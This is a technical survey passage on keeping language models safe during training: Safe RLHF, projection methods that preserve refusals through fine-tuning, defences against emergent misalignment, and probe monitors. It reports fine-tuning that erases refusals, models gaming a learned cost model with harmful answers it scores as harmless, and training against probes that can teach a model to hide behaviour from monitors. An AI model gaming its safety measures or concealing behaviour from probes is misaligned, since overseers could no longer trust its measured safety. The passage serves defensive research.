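The nearest safe action may not be the best substitute for an unsafe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, compared projection with *replacement* and *masking*. Replacement executes some other action known to be safe, which need not be close to the proposal, while masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement performed best. Projection puts actions on the edge of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make them unsafe, so Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge, much as Dalal and colleagues did with their walls. All three methods require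 expertise in formal verification to work out which actions are safe. Markgraf and colleagues did not test replacement, so it is unclear whether it would still beat their improved versions of projection.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is its response. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's preferences between responses, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published at a 2024 conference, splits this signal in two. People judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$ each learn from one set of judgements. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the resulting problem as

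$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x, y)\big] \le \tau$$

for prompts $x$ and responses $y$. The KL term is a soft penalty with a fixed coefficient $\beta$ that keeps the model close to the one it started from. CPO's trust region, by contrast, is a limit on each update.

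Safe RLHF enforces the cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier and, like Stooke and colleagues, divides by $1 + \lambda$ to keep updates a reasonable size. The setup is still a common test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies its own Lagrangian algorithm to it, using public reward and cost models trained on the same kind of human judgements.

The limit again applies to the average cost. Suppose harmless responses have a cost of −2 and harmful ones 10. A model that gives a harmful response 10% of the time has an average cost of −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a large fixed penalty but has the same problem, because the penalty applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit.

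Several successors change the constraint or how it is enforced. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence, which addresses sampling error. For example, if the costs of 1,000 test responses have a standard deviation of 5, their average has a standard error of 0.16, and a one-sided 95% test would require that average to be about 0.26 below the limit. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so it can restrict the worst responses as well as the average. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates its answer.

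Action projection is hard to apply to text because no formula defines which answers are harmless. A filter that swaps flagged answers for a fixed refusal is closer to what Krasowski and colleagues call action replacement, and it depends on its harm classifier.

Safe RLHF likewise depends on its cost model. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a cost function can also be learned from human judgements, as Safe RLHF later did, and that it may carry over to new tasks better than a reward function, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a good reason to keep reward and cost separate, but it doesn't make the learned cost accurate. A language model trained against a cost model can learn to produce harmful answers that the cost model scores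 as harmless. The measured cost would then stay within the limit while actual harm increased, so developers need to check the result with human reviewers or a classifier not used in training.

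## Keeping safety behaviour through fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune chatbots for their own tasks, and even harmless data can undo much of a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that it did not recognizably refuse rose from 3% to 87%. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average rating of the answers rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of them were probably not very harmful. Training on just 100 harmful examples raised the average rating to 4.66. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was less affected by the harmless data, which at a suitable learning rate raised the share of requests it did not refuse by only about three percentage points.

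Fine-tuning a model on one bad behaviour can also make it behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered this *emergent misalignment* in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevented this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusals. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

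No formula defines safety behaviour, so each method enforces a measurable proxy for it. A method may keep the weight change within a "safety subspace", keep the outputs close to the original model's, or stop training from using a particular direction in the activations. The model's safety behaviour can still change when any of these constraints is satisfied.

### Projecting the weight change after training

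LoRA, the method on which QLoRA is based, adds a trained low-rank matrix $\Delta W$ to some of the frozen weight matrices. Safe LoRA corrects $\Delta W$ once, after training, so Adam's rescaling doesn't affect the projection. It subtracts the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the chat model. The difference, $V$, is supposed to contain the directions that matter for safety. The exact projection and the faster formula that Hsu and colleagues normally use are

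$$\Delta W \leftarrow V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top \Delta W \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow \frac{V V^\top}{\|V\|_F}\, \Delta W$$

They apply the formula only to layers where it would change the direction of $\Delta W$ a lot. In one test, they trained Llama-2 to summarize dialogues and mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. Correcting about 11% of the layers gave these results:

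| Model | Summary quality (word overlap) | Harmfulness, 1 to 5 | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |

It is doubtful that the reason this works is that $V$ points towards safety. The fast formula multiplies the part of $\Delta W$ along each output direction of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, where $\sigma_i$ is the matching singular value, so it is not a projection. These factors add up to $\|V\|_F$. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, they would average one only if the typical entry of $V$ were about 1, which is far larger than the weights. The formula therefore shrinks most of the change towards zero. When Hsu and colleagues applied it to every layer after training on harmful examples alone, the model's scores returned almost exactly to their original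 values, as they would if the formula had erased the fine-tuning.

The exact formula, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, has the opposite problem because it can change nothing. The matrices modified in Llama-2-7B are square, and if $V$ is also invertible, the formula gives the identity matrix. The paper still reports a harmfulness score of 1.18 with this version, so $V$ was probably close to singular and rounding affected the result. A better test of the safety subspace would shrink the same layers by the same amount without using $V$. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that weight differences like $V$ carry general learning, which is another reason to doubt the safety subspace.

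### Removing the conflict from the gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, correct the gradient during training instead. Their method, SafeGrad, computes a gradient $g_u$ on the user's data and a gradient $g_s$ on trusted safety examples, then combines them:

$$g = g_u - \frac{\min(0,\; g_u^\top g_s)}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s + \rho\, g_s$$

The middle term removes the part of the user's gradient that opposes safety. This is the half-space projection that Ma and colleagues tested, applied before the optimizer. The last term lowers the safety loss, as replay does. A small enough plain gradient step would always lower that loss, because $g^\top g_s$ is at least $\rho\|g_s\|^2$. But SafeGrad uses AdamW, whose rescaling removes this guarantee.

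Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment classification task. The defences used 100 safety examples. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 34.9% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% |

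SafeGrad's accuracy on the sentiment task averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% without protection. Comparing SafeGrad with mixing safety examples into the training data doesn't show how much the projection contributed, because the mixed-in examples made up only about 9% of the data, whereas SafeGrad added the safety gradient at full weight to every step. The form of the safety loss also mattered. With only ten safety examples, training the model to match the original model's full output probabilities left 4.6% of answers unsafe, while training it on the refusal texts alone left 31.5%. Matching the probabilities requires running the original model too, and the whole method used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

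Refusals can also weaken without conflicting gradients. In SafeGrad's measurements, the average cosine between the two gradients fell from 0.02 on harmless data to −0.16 on entirely harmful data. Harmless data therefore gives the projection nothing to remove on average, but it can still weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise concludes that conflicting examples are sufficient to break safety but not necessary.

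*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation based on curvature. Fine-tuning may start out perpendicular to the directions that affect safety, but the curvature of its loss can bend the path towards them. If this pushes the weights in a sensitive direction with constant acceleration $a$, they have moved by $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ after training for time $t$. If the safety loss has curvature $\kappa$ in that direction, it has risen by

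$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\frac{a t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\kappa a^2 t^4}{8}$$

so training twice as long does sixteen times the damage. The paper proves a fourth-power law of this kind under certain geometric conditions and argues that it undermines projections based only on the starting point. SafeGrad should be less vulnerable, because it recomputes the safety gradient at every step, but it can repair only damage that shows up on its own safety examples.

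### Null spaces, for safety and for ability

*Null-space* methods, like the Gradient Projection Memory method described earlier, allow only weight changes that keep a layer's output the same on selected inputs. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies this rule to harmful prompts. It collects the layer's inputs on these prompts as the columns of a matrix $X$ and requires $\Delta W X = 0$. The layer's input on a new prompt is the sum of a part in the span of these columns and a remainder $x_\perp$ orthogonal to them, so the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x_\perp$. A jailbreak unlike any of the collected prompts may have a large remainder, so the model can stop refusing it even when the constraint holds exactly.

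*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to protect general ability during safety training. The method projects the safety gradient so that it should leave each layer's output nearly unchanged on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems went from 74.8% to 75.1%.

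They also compared this projection with the usual KL penalty. Training without either made the model safe but damaged its general ability. The penalty protected that ability but gave up much of the safety gain, because it pulled the model back towards its less safe starting point. The projection largely avoided this trade-off. However, their proof that the projection preserves ability assumes plain gradient steps. In their plots, the model's internal activations on general prompts moved about as much with the projection as with the KL penalty, so the constraint seems to have held only approximately.

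### Defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, then asked it unrelated questions. The defences were:

- a KL penalty on the training data, measured against the original model
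- a penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations
- *preventative steering*, a method from Chen and colleagues that adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training
- *inoculation prompting*, which instructs the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards
- mixing in 5% of ordinary, well-behaved answers, chosen either at random or for their likely effect.

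To choose the answers, they looked for those that deliberately misaligned models found much less likely than the original model did, and then removed refusals. Averaging their results over the four kinds of training data gives:

| Defence | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Incoherent on unrelated questions | Bad answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
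| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good answers | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good answers | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column shows whether the model still learned what the data taught, which in this test was to give bad advice on one topic. The KL penalty and preventative steering interfered with that learning. The activation-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested, so it may have been too weak.

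Kaczér and colleagues also tried the defences on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify formulas in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these problems, but with the KL penalty the model solved at most 1%, no more than before training. On questions in Faroese, however, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty than without it. Preventative steering failed when they trained a smaller model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering but fell to 38% with strong steering, probably because the model was learning from its own answers and the steering made those answers worse.

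They conclude that mixing in selected answers works best overall. The evidence is weaker for the 32-billion-parameter model, where mixing in 5% selected answers still left 4.5% of responses misaligned, compared with 0.6% for preventative steering and 30.3% for no defence. Most of these figures also come from single runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on response length.

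The average KL divergence can also be small when behaviour changes greatly on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and the probability that the model refuses it falls from 99% to 1%. If we count only whether the model refuses, the divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, but this raises the average by only 0.00045. If the training data contains no dangerous prompts, the change adds nothing to the average measured on that data.

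### Steering, and projecting directions out of the activations

To apply preventative steering, Chen and colleagues first find the "evil" direction by subtracting the model's average activations under a helpful prompt from those under an evil one. They add this vector during training and remove it afterwards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

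For example, suppose the model fits the bad answers best when its activation along the evil direction is 5. Ordinary training would teach the weights to produce 5. If steering supplies 5, the weights learn to add nothing, and the activation returns to 0 when steering stops. If steering supplies 8, the weights learn to produce −3. If steering instead pushes away from evil by subtracting 5, the weights must learn to produce 10, which remains after steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar result in 2026. Nadaf reports that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from such a direction during fine-tuning raised its misalignment from 24% to 51%, with only one run per setting.

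*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, projects unwanted directions out of the activations during training:

$$h \leftarrow h - U U^\top h$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions. Training then cannot lower the loss by changing $h$ along those directions.

Nadaf tested this operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read the same answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and took the main differences in its activations as the directions to remove.

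| Projection | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Random directions removed from the activations | 27.5% |
| Reckless-speaker directions removed from the activations | 0.0% |

The projection also completely stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, rather than only stopping the bad behaviour from spreading beyond that data. Harmless fine-tuning still worked normally under the same projection.

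Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect. In that test, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection. One likely reason is that a layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If a layer writes twice its input along an unwanted direction, freezing that factor of two does not stop earlier layers from raising the input from 0 to 3, which raises the output from 0 to 6. The weight constraint holds exactly, but the activation still moves. (The two tests also trained different sets of matrices, so they are not a perfectly matched pair.)

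Projecting the directions out of a model's activations after training had misaligned it was less effective too, removing only about a third of the misalignment. The source of the directions also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

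### A penalty that training can get around

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a soft penalty on 20 features from a sparse autoencoder. They chose features that changed when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became misaligned, that could make the original model misaligned when strengthened, and that could repair the misaligned model when reversed. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

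$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activation in the original model on the same text. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite sign. Movement in the safe direction costs nothing.

After the model was fine-tuned for one pass on data containing bad financial advice, 40% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, an intermediate penalty strength removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced learning of the trained behaviour by only about 4%. Penalizing random features instead did not produce this benefit.

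The penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty on the outputs. This is the closest available comparison between preventative steering and a penalty on internal activations, but the two methods acted on different directions, so the result may reflect the choice of directions rather than how they were constrained. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test mixing in good answers, the method that Kaczér and colleagues preferred.

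When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that it still returned when they froze all the layers after the penalized one, so those layers did not need to change. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment. The signal was therefore present in that layer, apparently in directions that the 20 features did not cover. The researchers searched the layer again and found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower.

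### Keeping monitors valid

Developers can also watch for unsafe behaviour with a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Further training can change those activations and make the probe unreliable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) left its probes unchanged while fine-tuning Qwen models on refusals. Probes that described each activation by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples remained more reliable than standard ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can also still work after a model is fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, which is a larger change than most fine-tuning.

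Using a probe as part of the loss is riskier, because penalizing a monitored signal can teach a model to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that after training against probes, a new probe fitted to the changed model still separated harmful from harmless examples almost as well as one fitted to the original model. This shows that the information was still in the model, but a developer who kept using the old probe might not see it. Some later layers also became harder to read when the training probe was retrained during the process.

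Even an accurate probe may not predict how the model will act. *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that harmless fine-tuning can preserve a model's internal representation of safety while disrupting the later layers that turn it into a refusal. A probe on the earlier layers could then correctly classify a request as dangerous even though the model answers it.
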